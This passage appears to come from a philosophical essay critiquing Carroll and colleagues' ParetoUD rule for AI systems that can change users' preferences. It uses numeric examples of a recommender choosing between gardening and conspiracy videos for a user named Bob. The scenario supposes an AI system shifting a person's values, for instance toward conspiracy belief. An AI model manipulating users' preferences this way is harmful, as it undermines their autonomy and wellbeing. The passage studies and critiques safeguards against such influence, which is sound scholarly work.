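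We can't find the right criterion by studying the numbers alone, because the same numbers can describe very different cases. If we replace the conspiracy videos with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many people will think the influence is good. Adding the person's current standards to the description of the state doesn't help either, since we still have to decide which standards should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues also note that their model can't directly represent a wish to have different standards, such as Giang's wish to care more about frivolity.

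ParetoUD, their own proposal, is meant to avoid having to decide which influence is legitimate. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among the policies that qualify, the system must choose one that can't be improved by some standards without being made worse by others. A tutor could therefore change what a student wants if the student would approve of the lessons both before and after the change. For Bob, though, only doing nothing qualifies.

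Under the rule, standards that Bob might never have can also rule out a choice. Suppose the system has 51 steps and can also show gardening videos, each worth 10 to Bob now and −1 to the conspiracy theorist he could become. The rule forbids showing him 51 gardening videos, because they total −51 by the conspiracy theorist's standards, even though watching them won't make him one. But the system may show him 50 gardening videos and one conspiracy video, which total 400 by his present standards and 50 by the conspiracy theorist's. It may also show him 47 gardening videos and four conspiracy videos, which total 70 and 353. Neither is better by both standards, so the system still needs weights to choose between them.
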